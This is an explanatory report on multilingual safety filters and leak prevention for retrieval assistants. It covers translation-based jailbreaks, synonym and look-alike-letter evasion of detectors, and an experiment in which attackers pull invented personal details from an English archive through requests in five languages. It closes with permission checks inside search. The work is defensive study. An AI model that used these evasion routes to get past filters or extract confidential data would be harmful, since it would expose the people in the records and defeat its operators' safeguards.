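### Synonyms and other languages

Cleaning restores a word only if the original letters are still recognisable. Shill and Nandi also replaced about a fifth of the words in their texts with synonyms. Cleaning restored none of these documents, and their similarity to the originals, measured by shared groups of three letters, was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after. One detector, Binoculars, caught 74 per cent of the AI texts before the synonym replacement and 30 per cent after it.

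The earlier question "what do engineers earn" still gets past the word list. It contains only basic English letters and spaces, so none of the four normal forms changes it, and there are no invisible characters or foreign look-alikes to remove.

Replacing look-alike letters may garble a translated question. The Russian word for salary, "зарплата", contains letters that resemble the Latin "a" and "p". Replacing them would produce a mix of alphabets that neither a Russian word list nor a multilingual embedding model would recognise reliably. An operator can avoid this by replacing look-alikes only in words that already mix alphabets. The Russian question then reaches the filter intact, but an English word list still can't match it.

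## Questions in five languages to an English archive

An operator can instead use a language model, which can process both English and Russian, to assess each question before the search runs. The model may still be less accurate outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. Translation raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent.

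More recent results are mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models. Of these configurations, 22 failed most often in English.

Both experiments asked a model for harmful content directly. An office assistant also has to find a document, and that search can fail in another language too. Li and colleagues, whose Swahili block rates came up earlier, tested the whole process, from search to answer, with questions in five languages on an English archive. With only a filter on the answers, English questions caused the most leaks. After they added a judge, the only remaining leaks were in Arabic and Swahili.

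### A hundred documents with one secret each

The archive held 100 English documents: workplace emails, medical notes, support tickets and legal excerpts. Each contained one invented personal detail. There were 20 names, 20 postal addresses, 20 email addresses, 20 phone numbers and 20 nine-digit identity numbers. No model could have learned these details in training, so any that appeared in an answer came from the archive. (Models can also leak personal details from memory when users ask in another language, the subject of *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025).)

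Each document also had a unique label that was not secret, such as a project name or ticket number. The simulated attacker knew the label and wanted the personal detail, much as an employee might know of a complaint but not who made it. The attacker made three types of request for each document: a direct question, a request for a summary and a request that began with a worked example. With 100 documents and five languages, there were 1,500 trials.

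One small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, translated the English requests into Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili, judged whether to block each one, and wrote the answers in the user's language. The judge's instructions and examples were in English. The search used BGE-M3, the embedding model from the earlier test of forbidden examples, and gave the answering model the top five results. A pattern filter then checked each answer for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit numbers.

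A document counted as leaked in a language if at least one of its three requests revealed the exact detail. The table shows the results for the 40 documents with names and postal addresses, but the block rates cover all 300 requests in each language.

| Language | Documents leaked, answer filter only | Requests the judge blocked | Documents leaked, judge and answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 100% | 0 |
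| German | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 96.0% | 0 |
| Arabic | 30 of 40 (75.0%) | 96.3% | 3 |
| Chinese | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 97.7% | 0 |
| Swahili | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 76.7% | 7 |

### Why other languages leaked less without the judge

With the answer filter alone, switching from English to Swahili halved the number of documents that leaked. No other language differed clearly from English. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 77.5 to 97.5 per cent for English and 27.5 to 57.5 per cent for Swahili. The interval for Chinese just touches the English interval, and the intervals for German and Arabic overlap it.

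Part of the reason is that the search returned the right document 16 to 29 percentage points less often for translated requests than for English ones. The translator left the label unchanged in only 70 to 73 per cent of translated requests. Without the right ticket number, the search has little to distinguish one support ticket from another.

The damaged labels may matter more than the change of language. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) tested the same embedding model on laws and travel advice from the United Arab Emirates. When the documents were in English, Arabic questions retrieved a passage with the answer 89 per cent of the time for the laws and 91 per cent for the travel advice, compared with 86 and 93 per cent for English questions. But these figures count the first 20 results, and a drop in ranking might show up only in the first five. The result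 also depends on the embedding model. With multilingual-e5-large, Arabic questions retrieved a passage with the answer from the English laws only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for English questions.

Damaged labels don't explain the whole difference. When Li and colleagues counted only documents whose label had survived in at least one translated request, English requests still leaked the most. The translator also cut 43 to 67 per cent of the direct questions in Chinese, German and Swahili to stubs of under 30 characters, though some of the Chinese ones may be complete questions, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English. None of the summary requests was that short. Among these, English requests leaked from 70 per cent of the documents, and those in the other languages from 30 to 47.5 per cent.

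The scoring may have missed some leaks. If an Arabic or Chinese answer spelled an English name in its own script, the researchers didn't count it, although a reader would learn the name. A looser score that counted any fragment of at least four characters raised the rates by at most 5 points, but it couldn't detect these names either. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so this problem can't explain much of its low figure.

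The low Swahili figure is poor protection, because whatever stops an attacker from getting a name also stops an honest employee from getting an answer. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (*AfriGuard*, 2026) call a similar effect "incidental non-assistance". They sent harmful requests in ten African languages to various models and found that many replies were harmless only because they were garbled or incomplete. On a scale from 0 to 100, the language quality of replies from Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of the model in the archive test, averaged 8 in the African languages and 74 in English. For the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna, the scores were 86 and 99. A company that switched to a stronger model would serve its Swahili speakers better, but it might lose most of this accidental protection.

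### Why patterns catch phone numbers but miss names

None of the 60 documents with email addresses, phone numbers or identity numbers leaked in any language, even without the judge. A short pattern can describe the form of these details, such as an "@" followed by a domain name or a run of nine digits. That form stays the same when the rest of the answer is in Swahili.

Names have no fixed form. "Rose Field" could be a person or a meadow, and a pattern that looks for two capitalised words would also match "Human Resources". Arabic and Chinese don't have capital letters. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) used patterns to find email addresses and phone numbers in text, but needed trained models to find names.

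The pattern filter stopped some answers containing names or addresses, but only because a ticket number or other string of digits in the answer happened to match a pattern. The 87.5 per cent figure for English already accounts for these accidental blocks.

The perfect result for numbers also depends on the test. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) points out that phone, tax and passport numbers have different formats in different countries, so a company needs patterns for every country whose data it holds. Stricter patterns reduce false alarms but miss more real numbers. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* accepted only phone numbers with an international prefix in its search, which would miss most numbers in an office directory. Li and colleagues also counted only exact copies as leaks. If an Arabic answer gave a phone number in the digits commonly used with Arabic script, it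 would not count as a leak even if it passed the filter.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors of personal data on 1,000 invented texts in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, which combines patterns with a trained recogniser for names, found 23 per cent of the details that appeared in full but only 2 per cent of those that appeared in part, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent of the partial details. These results show how much a few patterns miss, although the test put Presidio at a disadvantage because it covered 51 kinds of detail, including religion and job titles, and Presidio found almost nothing in many of these categories.

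A small trained model, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, could replace the patterns. Privacy Filter uses context to detect personal data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*, it covers names and addresses but struggles with text in languages other than English. Even with better detection, the operator would face the harder problem of deciding which names to remove, because most names in an office archive aren't secret. An assistant that removed every name couldn't tell an employee who runs the help desk. The pattern filter also removes too much, since it would block the help desk's email address.

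### What the judge added

Adding the judge reversed the ranking of the languages by documents leaked. English requests had leaked the most, but the judge blocked all 300 of them, so they leaked none and Swahili requests leaked the most.

The block rate alone doesn't predict how many documents leak. In German the judge let 12 requests through and nothing leaked, while in Arabic it let 11 through and three documents leaked. A request that passes the judge can still fail at a later step, and with so few requests, the difference may also be due to chance.

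The test found no leaks from 40 documents, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the system leaked from 5 per cent of such documents, a sample of 40 would show no leaks about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰). Li and colleagues put the upper limit at 6.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit applies only to documents and requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a user who sees a refusal and tries a fourth version.

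The test used the same 40 documents for every language, so the differences can easily be tested against chance. Three documents leaked in Arabic but not in English. If language made no difference, each would have been equally likely to leak only in English, and the chance of all three leaking only in Arabic would be 1 in 8. Seven documents leaked in Swahili but not in English, and the same calculation gives 1 in 128. The judge is therefore probably worse in Swahili than in English, but the evidence that it is worse in Arabic is weak.

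### Translating back and changing the judge's instructions

The researchers tried two changes to the judge. In the first, Qwen translated each request back into English before judging it. In the second, the judge's instructions and examples were in the language of the request. The table shows the share of requests that each version blocked.

| Language | English instructions | Translated back to English | Instructions in the request's language |
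|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| German | 96.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Neither change helped with Swahili. Translating the requests back into English should have helped if the judge's only problem was reading Swahili, but the same model did the translating and may have made the same mistakes. The requests had also been translated twice, from English to Swahili and back, and could have lost meaning each time, whereas a Swahili speaker's question would be translated only once. The result is therefore weak evidence against translation as a defence.

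Other research is more encouraging. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, tested filters for abusive language in 17 languages. Translating a text into English before classifying it worked better than the best available classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 comparisons, excluding classifiers trained on the same kind of data. The benefit was larger where the translation was better. Translation also improved a language model's accuracy as a judge in six of seven languages with little training text. The texts were comments that people had written themselves, though, and insults may survive translation better than the purpose of a question does. An operator translating first can at least use a dedicated translation model, as the filter *X-Guard* (2025) does, so that the judge doesn't have to process Swahili itself.

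The instructions in other languages closed the small gaps in Chinese and German. For Swahili, the difference from the English instructions was only six requests out of 300, which could be chance. The sets of instructions also differed in wording and in the number of examples, so language may not explain any of the changes. This judge did worst on Swahili requests for summaries, blocking 60 per cent of them.

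### Showing the judge the document

The third repair gave the judge both the request and the document containing the secret. The researchers tested it on 17 requests, five in Arabic and 12 in Swahili, that had leaked a detail past the judge when its instructions were in the request's language. The judge now blocked 15 of them.

The judge had already allowed all 17 requests, so any change to its input could only raise the number blocked, and the improvement may look larger than it is. Li and colleagues don't report what happened with an unrelated document attached. They also supplied the correct document themselves, though in these 17 cases the search had found it too. A real assistant would have to run the search first and show the judge all five results, including up to four unrelated to the request.

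Irrelevant text can make a model worse at judging whether a request is harmful. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages found by a search. The passages changed about 11 per cent of the judgments, and 72 per cent of those changes were from right to wrong. The number of passages made little difference, and even one changed some judgments. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the changes in some models but did not solve the problem.

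She and her colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The passages changed about 14 per cent of the judgments, mostly from wrong to right. The researchers suggest that harmless text makes a judge more likely to allow whatever accompanies it, which reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through.

Showing the judge a document with a secret in it may also make it refuse harmless requests. Suppose an employee asks how to book a removal van for an old desk, and the search returns the memo on moving the headquarters. A judge that reads the memo may refuse the question because the memo is confidential. Li and colleagues ran no ordinary requests, so the 15 blocks could come from a judge that now interprets the requests correctly or from one that refuses anything attached to a personal detail. They describe the result as a clue to the cause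 of the leaks, not as a defence ready for use.

### Does translation hide the purpose of a request?

Li and colleagues suggest that translation obscures the purpose of a request. The judge receives only the request, while the answering model also receives the document. A request with little more than a ticket number looks harmless to the judge, but the answering model has the whole ticket and may well reply with the customer's name.

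The second half of this explanation is convincing, because the answering model did reproduce names when answering requests the judge had considered harmless. There is less evidence that translation removed the purpose of those requests. The failure of back-translation fits that idea, since a second translation can't restore a purpose lost in the first, but it fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that Qwen is bad at Swahili and misreads requests whose purpose is still clear. Stubs don't explain the pattern either, because the translator produced many more of them in Chinese and German than in Arabic, but only Arabic leaked.

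The researchers also tried a simple list of words that signal a request for personal data. It let through at least one leaking request for 8 of the 17 Swahili documents at risk, about the same as the judge's 7. These misses would make sense if the translations had lost the listed words. But the list also let through leaking requests for 12 of the 25 Chinese documents at risk, where the judge missed none, so the list itself may be poor.

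The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from a different judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the same English instructions, it blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests, including at least 298 of the 300 in Swahili. If Mistral can distinguish these requests from ordinary ones, their purpose survived translation and Qwen failed to detect it. But Mistral may block almost everything that mentions a ticket number, and the researchers did not measure how often it blocks ordinary requests. Testing it on a few hundred ordinary questions in Swahili would show whether it can distinguish the two.

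Bad translation may still explain individual cases. In Zhang and colleagues' test, translation quality accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much harder requests were for models to handle safely in another language. But some of the most extreme cases were severe mistranslations, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. The translations in that test also appear to be much better than Qwen's. Native speakers rated only 40 of 945 as poor or unintelligible, whereas Qwen damaged more than a quarter of the labels.

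All the requests in the archive test began as English templates. Li and colleagues propose repeating the test with about 200 requests written by native speakers, a separate translation system and a judge from another model family. Native speakers would probably state their purpose more clearly, which would help the judge. They would probably also type the ticket number correctly and write questions that the search and the answering model handle better, so more requests that got past the judge would succeed. A company with Swahili-speaking staff can't predict from this test which effect would be larger. To find out, it would have to ask them to write both forbidden and ordinary questions and run those through its own system.

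## Safety classifiers built for many languages

The judge in that test was a general-purpose model following written instructions. Developers also train classifiers specifically to flag harmful requests, and most of these learn to detect hate speech, instructions for crimes and similar content. An operator can run a separate classifier for each language, translate every request into English before filtering it, or run one multilingual classifier on everything. Results from these classifiers show how well each design works across languages, but a company would still have to train or instruct a filter to recognise questions about salaries or an office move.

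### Separate filters, translation or one classifier

A separate filter for each language needs labelled examples in that language and people who can check them. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes classifiers for Polish alone. The effort can be worthwhile. Meta's *Translate, then Detect* otherwise favoured translating text into English, but translation beat classifiers trained on matching text in only three of seven languages. The work grows with each language, because every filter needs its own training data, threshold and updates. *IndicGuard* (2026) reduces this work by covering a group of Indian languages with one model. It lost little accuracy on Assamese, Dogri and Nepali, although its training data included none of them.

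Separate filters also depend on a program that detects the language of each request, and a question of three or four words gives that program little evidence. If it sends a Swahili question to the Polish filter, the question will probably pass. No single-language filter is right for a question that mixes languages. An employee in Nairobi might write a Swahili sentence with the English words "salary band" in the middle, and the training data for both the Swahili and the English filter may lack such sentences. The company could run all its filters on every request, but ten filters that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of legitimate requests could together flag up to 10 per cent.

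An operator that translates requests into English before checking them needs only one English filter, but the translation system adds cost and delay to every request in another language. Translation helps least in languages with little text, although operators probably need it most there. Some language models also refuse to translate abusive text. If the filter checks the refusal message instead of the request, it will probably find nothing wrong, so an operator should treat a failed translation as an unchecked request. After Meta's researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, it translated every request in a sample that the original model had refused. The extra training improved detection mainly in languages with plenty of text.

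*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists mixed-language text and dialect among the inputs most prone to translation errors. If the language detector labels a mixed question as English, the system may skip translation and pass the Swahili words to the English filter unchanged. But when translation works, it can help the filter catch requests that would otherwise pass. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested Google's ShieldGemma filter on mixed-language prompts for image generators, before and after translating the foreign parts. The filter flagged less than 10 per cent of prompts in either form, but it flagged 2.13 per cent of all prompts only after translation. More than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English therefore passed in their mixed form.

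A multilingual classifier scores the request in its original language, so it needs language detection only if the operator sets a separate threshold for each language, as the library of English examples required. Its base model must already be able to process the languages, and it needs training examples in many of them. Its failures are harder to notice than a failed translation because it produces a score for any text, even in a language it can't process.

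### PolyGuard's 17 languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a multilingual classifier on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Thai and Czech but no African language. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English safety dataset, and 0.43 million came from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o and another language model labelled the English examples, a third model settled their disagreements, and each translation kept the label of its original. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations. Adding these conversations made the classifier more robust to mixed-language text.

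The researchers checked 50 texts in each of the 16 other languages, with three readers for each text. The readers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average but agreed only moderately on what was harmful, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, slightly above the 0.39 in the earlier privacy survey. However, the majority's verdict on a translation nearly always matched its verdict on the English original, with an alpha of 0.94. Copying the English labels was therefore reasonable for these languages, which all have plenty of text for training translation systems.

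The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and catch rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect filter scores 100 per cent. The scores are for the version of PolyGuard built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test set | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 35.3 |

The decline is 5 to 8 points on three sets but 37 on XSafety. Google's moderation service scored 41.8 on XSafety's other languages, higher than PolyGuard. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because XSafety's prompts are short, while PolyGuard trained on longer ones. Questions to an office assistant are usually short too, so PolyGuard's other scores may overstate how well it would do on them.

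### CREST: training on 13 languages to cover 100

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages without collecting training examples in each. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 and averaged the embeddings for each language, using XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in those languages. They then clustered the languages into eight groups with similar averages. From each group they picked one or two languages with more available text, 13 in all: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. They translated an English dataset of about 30,000 human-labelled training examples into the other 12 and trained XLM-R to classify them.

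The method relies on requests with the same meaning having similar embeddings in related languages. If a Hindi request and its Assamese translation are close together, a boundary learned in Hindi between harmful and harmless requests should also work in Assamese. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese.

Choosing the right language group seems to matter less than the method implies. On six Indian languages, a version trained only on Hindi scored 86.3, while one trained only on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version scored less than a point higher than the Hindi one. Training on both languages scored highest in both groups, at about 87. Much of the transfer may therefore come from XLM-R's original multilingual training.

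The larger CREST model averaged 86.3 in English across six test sets. In 11 languages that have little available text and weren't in its safety training, such as Hausa, Pashto and Georgian, its averages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3. This small gap may be misleading, because three of the six sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, and a filter that flagged everything would score 100 on them.

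JailbreakBench is more informative because half its requests are harmless, so a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 50 per cent and an F1 score of 66.7. The larger CREST model scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The decline from English to these two languages is several times the average one, though the scores don't show whether the filter missed more harmful requests or raised more false alarms.

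CREST's F1 score of 92.5 on a set of harmful requests that mix languages implies that it caught 86 per cent of them, compared with about 83 per cent for PolyGuard and 62 per cent for Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter. This set has no harmless requests either, so we can't tell from it whether CREST would also refuse the Nairobi employee's ordinary questions.

### OmniGuard: a classifier inside the answering model

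Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoided a separate filter model altogether. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers representing the text. OmniGuard is a small classifier that takes the numbers from one of these layers. To choose the layer, the researchers computed a score *U* from English sentences *e* and their translations *l*:

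*U* = average cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ᵢ) − average cos(*e*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ) for *i* ≠ *j*

The first average compares each sentence with its own translation, and the second compares it with translations of other sentences. A high score means the numbers depend more on meaning than on language. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81. The researchers translated 2,800 English examples into 52 other languages and 20 artificial encodings, and trained the classifier on about half of these versions.

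| Filter | Languages with much text | Languages with little text | Artificial encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard (strict version) | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

These accuracies suggest that OmniGuard is better than PolyGuard in languages with little text and worse in languages with plenty. But most of the translated test sets again contain only harmful requests, so flagging any text in them counts as correct. AegisGuard did better on artificial encodings than on real languages with little text, perhaps because it flags text it can't interpret. On the two translated sets in which about half the texts are harmless, PolyGuard was slightly more accurate than OmniGuard (78.3 against 76.7 per cent, and 76.5 against 75.1). OmniGuard's lead on the other sets may therefore come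 partly from flagging more text, harmful or not.

OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds on a test where PolyGuard took almost seven minutes, because the answering model has already done most of the computation. However, OmniGuard needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't work with a closed model such as GPT. It also averages those numbers over the whole prompt. In a document assistant, the prompt normally includes several retrieved passages, which would dilute the request's effect on the average. The operator could have the model process the request separately, but that would lose much of the speed advantage.

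*HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) describes a stronger classifier designed to reduce false alarms. Its training data pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject and in similar wording. The data also balances harmful and harmless examples across 46 languages, so that the classifier does not learn to treat a foreign language as a warning sign. On seven mainly English test sets, the smaller version caught 90.5 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, it would refuse about 430 of the 9,950 legitimate requests in the earlier office example. HaloGuard has fewer than a billion parameters but outperformed models of up to 27 billion.

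### How large is the gap between languages?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much safety declines outside English. Both measured whether models themselves refuse harmful requests, and neither tested a separate filter.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the internal representations of requests in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the average representation of harmless English requests from that of harmful ones. The difference, *r*(English), is a direction associated with refusal. They computed *r*(language) in the same way for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

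retained signal = 100 × [*r*(English) · *r*(language)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

A score of 100 per cent means that harmful requests in the other language shift the model as far in the English refusal direction as English ones do, and zero means no shift in that direction. For direct translations, 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four languages scored below 10 per cent, and six of those were slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27 per cent. Native speakers also rewrote the requests to suit local culture, but this changed the results little.

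A weak signal in a language doesn't prove that a model can't recognise harm in that language, because the model may represent it in another direction. Qwen2.5 retained none of the English signal in Swahili, yet Li and colleagues' judge, a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, blocked 77 per cent of Swahili requests when explicitly instructed to look for them. OmniGuard's results also suggest that a larger model contains information about harm even in languages with little text, and that a classifier can use it.

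Zhang and colleagues instead judged 1.9 million actual replies from commercial models. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. These were mostly the same models run with different randomness settings, and 16 belonged to xAI's Grok family. Across those 16, harmful requests succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

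The researchers checked whether Grok's safer replies in other languages were garbled text, like the incidental non-assistance in *AfriGuard*, and found that incomprehension accounted for only 2.2 per cent. When they repeated the study with another set of requests, 22 configurations again failed most in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of Grok's. Which models do worst in English therefore seems to depend on the requests.

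The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Oppong and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had not trained them for safety in African languages. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models, probably with much more multilingual training. Swahili was the only African language in both studies, and Oppong and colleagues' one exception was also in Swahili. A large model could refuse often even if the internal signal in a small model is weak. Running both measurements on the same open models and requests would show how closely the signal predicts refusals.

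Averages can also hide failures on individual requests. After accounting for each model's general safety and each language's overall effect, Zhang and colleagues found that 44 per cent of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34 per cent in Swahili. The share was 17 to 27 per cent in the other seven languages. An adaptive user could exploit such a request even if the model were safer on average in Javanese.

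For separate filters, the gap between English and other languages depends heavily on training. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared filters on abusive prompts from RTP-LX. WildGuard, a filter aimed at English, scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which supports 119 languages, scored 91.5 in English and 88.2 in Arabic.

A filter that supports a language may perform differently in it on other subjects. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on conversations in ten African languages. Experts from six African countries wrote the original questions, on subjects such as health and religion. A language model wrote rules for each case, and two others wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers then translated everything with Google Translate. The table shows F1 scores for some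 of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Everything in English | African language, English policy | Conversation and policy in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

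PolyGuard did no worse in other languages than in English, but it scored poorly in all of them. If half the conversations broke the rules, flagging every one would have scored about 67. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard use fixed categories of harm that don't match these rules, which probably explains their low scores in English. DeepSeek and gpt-oss-safeguard, which can apply an operator's own policy, did much better. A company protecting its secrets would also need this ability, since general lists of harms don't cover things like a planned office move.

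### Tests translated from English

A classifier trained on machine translations can perform better on translated tests than it would with real users. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks published since 2019, 27 of them specifically for safety, and found that benchmarks often rely on translated English prompts and report averages that hide differences between languages.

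CREST illustrates both problems. Its training examples and most of its non-English tests came from machine translation, so a classifier can score higher on those tests by recognising translators' wording. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culture-specific examples, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, below both the smaller one (69.4) and PolyGuard (75.7). Bansal and Mishra cite CREST's weaker results there as evidence of the limits of translated data.

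Translation can also change how threatening a request seems. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 accurately translated requests that had unusually large differences in difficulty between languages. They found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, including references to US institutions that mean little elsewhere. In five of the 12, the translation made the request seem less threatening or less specific, or changed its formality. An English test may also omit the expressions that local people use to ask for the same thing.

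Mustafa and Wu recommend prompts written by native speakers, separate results for each language, tests of dialect and mixed-language text, and equal attention to false alarms. So when Swahili-speaking staff write test questions for an office assistant, they should include English words wherever they would normally use them.

### Does the language of the policy matter?

Operators of a filter that follows a written policy also have to decide whether to translate the policy. Mozilla.ai tested this for a humanitarian chatbot in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Three language models answered 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, in English and in Farsi. Three filters then judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi.

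| Filter | Change counted | Share of answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | At least two points on a five-point scale | 0 to 3% |
| Glider | At least two points on a five-point scale | 36 to 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | Verdict reversed | 10 to 21% |

The ranges cover answers from the three models. FlowJudge's consistency may be less impressive than it looks, because it gave nearly every answer a high score. Glider sometimes invented names, and such inventions were more common across the filters when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. The test was small, and one person provided the human ratings. Mozilla.ai averaged three runs of GPT-5-nano, but some of its verdicts might also have changed between runs with the same answer and policy.

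In Abdullahi and colleagues' tests, eight of the ten models that could apply a written policy scored higher on African-language conversations when the policy was in English rather than translated. But translation quality may explain part of the difference. Before the researchers removed poor translations, the policies in most languages had much lower quality scores than the conversations. In Igbo, for example, the policies averaged 43 out of 100 and the conversations 92. A policy written by a native speaker might work better than a translated one.

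A company with an English policy therefore has little reason to switch to a translation before testing whether it helps. It can run a few hundred logged requests under both versions and have native speakers label which ones the filter should block. Running each version twice would show how many verdicts change by chance.

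## Permission checks inside the search index

The filters described so far examine text, so their results depend on the wording, encoding and language of a request. A permission check instead uses the requester's identity and each document's labels, and it can run inside the search, before ranking.

### Ranking only what the user may read

Let allowed(*u*, *d*) be true if user *u* may read document *d*. For a query *q* and a collection *D*, the search returns

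results(*q*, *u*) = top *k* by cos(*q*, *d*) over {*d* in *D* : allowed(*u*, *d*)}

The query affects only the similarity score, so it can reorder the documents inside the braces but can't add one. An employee can ask about the office move in Swahili, in look-alike letters or as a question about parking, and the relocation memo still won't appear. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) give a similar formula, in which a document must exceed a relevance threshold and pass the access policy. They point out that a relevance score can't replace the policy, because the document that best matches a query may belong to another customer.

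The alternative is to search everything and remove forbidden results afterwards. Suppose an employee asks, "Are we moving to a new office next year?", and the search returns three documents. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Document | Similarity to the question | Employee may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation memo | 0.91 | no |
| Lease for the new building | 0.88 | no |
| Quote from a removal company | 0.84 | no |
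| Notice about new desks | 0.62 | yes |
| Parking rules | 0.55 | yes |
| Holiday calendar | 0.36 | yes |

A search limited to permitted documents returns the last three, while a search that fetches the top three from the whole collection and then removes the forbidden ones returns nothing. Both searches protect the memo, but the second also prevents the assistant from mentioning the new desks. An employee who gets answers about everything except moving may also guess that restricted documents on the subject exist.

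The operator can fetch extra candidates to replace those the permission check removes. If a user may read a share *p* of the collection, and those documents are spread evenly through the ranking, the search must fetch about *k*/*p* candidates to return *k* results. For a user who may read 2 per cent of the files, it would need about 250 candidates to return five results. The spread is rarely even, though, because documents on a confidential subject tend to resemble each other and rank together. Arceo and Narsing warn that filtering after the search misses more relevant documents as a shared collection grows. They recommend databases that can apply the permission rule during the search.

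Without a permission check, forbidden documents also displace useful ones from the results. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested an assistant that remembers conversations with different people. Excluding forbidden items before ranking raised the share of needed items among the first five results by 30 percentage points, compared with a search that ignored permissions. The advantage grew as the test added more similar facts about other people.

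Filtering during the search can reduce accuracy too. Searches of large collections often use approximate indexes, which save time by examining only some of the documents. Liu cites research showing that filters can violate the assumptions behind these indexes, so the search may miss documents that the user is allowed to read. This makes answers worse but doesn't reveal anything forbidden.

The user's identity has to come from the login system. If the assistant accepts a typed claim such as "I'm on the facilities team", access again depends on the wording of the request. Searching with the assistant's own account instead of the user's causes a similar problem, and Arceo and Narsing list this practice among the common weaknesses of AI agents. If that account can read every file, the check will let any user see the relocation memo.

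### Four designs and how they fail

| Design | How it works | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on passages | The search skips passages whose labels exclude the user | A label is missing, wrong or out of date |
| Separate indexes | Each group of users has its own index | Shared documents need several copies, and an old copy may remain |
| Database row rules | The database hides rows that the user may not read | The assistant connects through an account that can bypass the rules |
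| Filtering after retrieval | Software checks each result before the model receives it | Too few results remain, or some part of the program skips the check |

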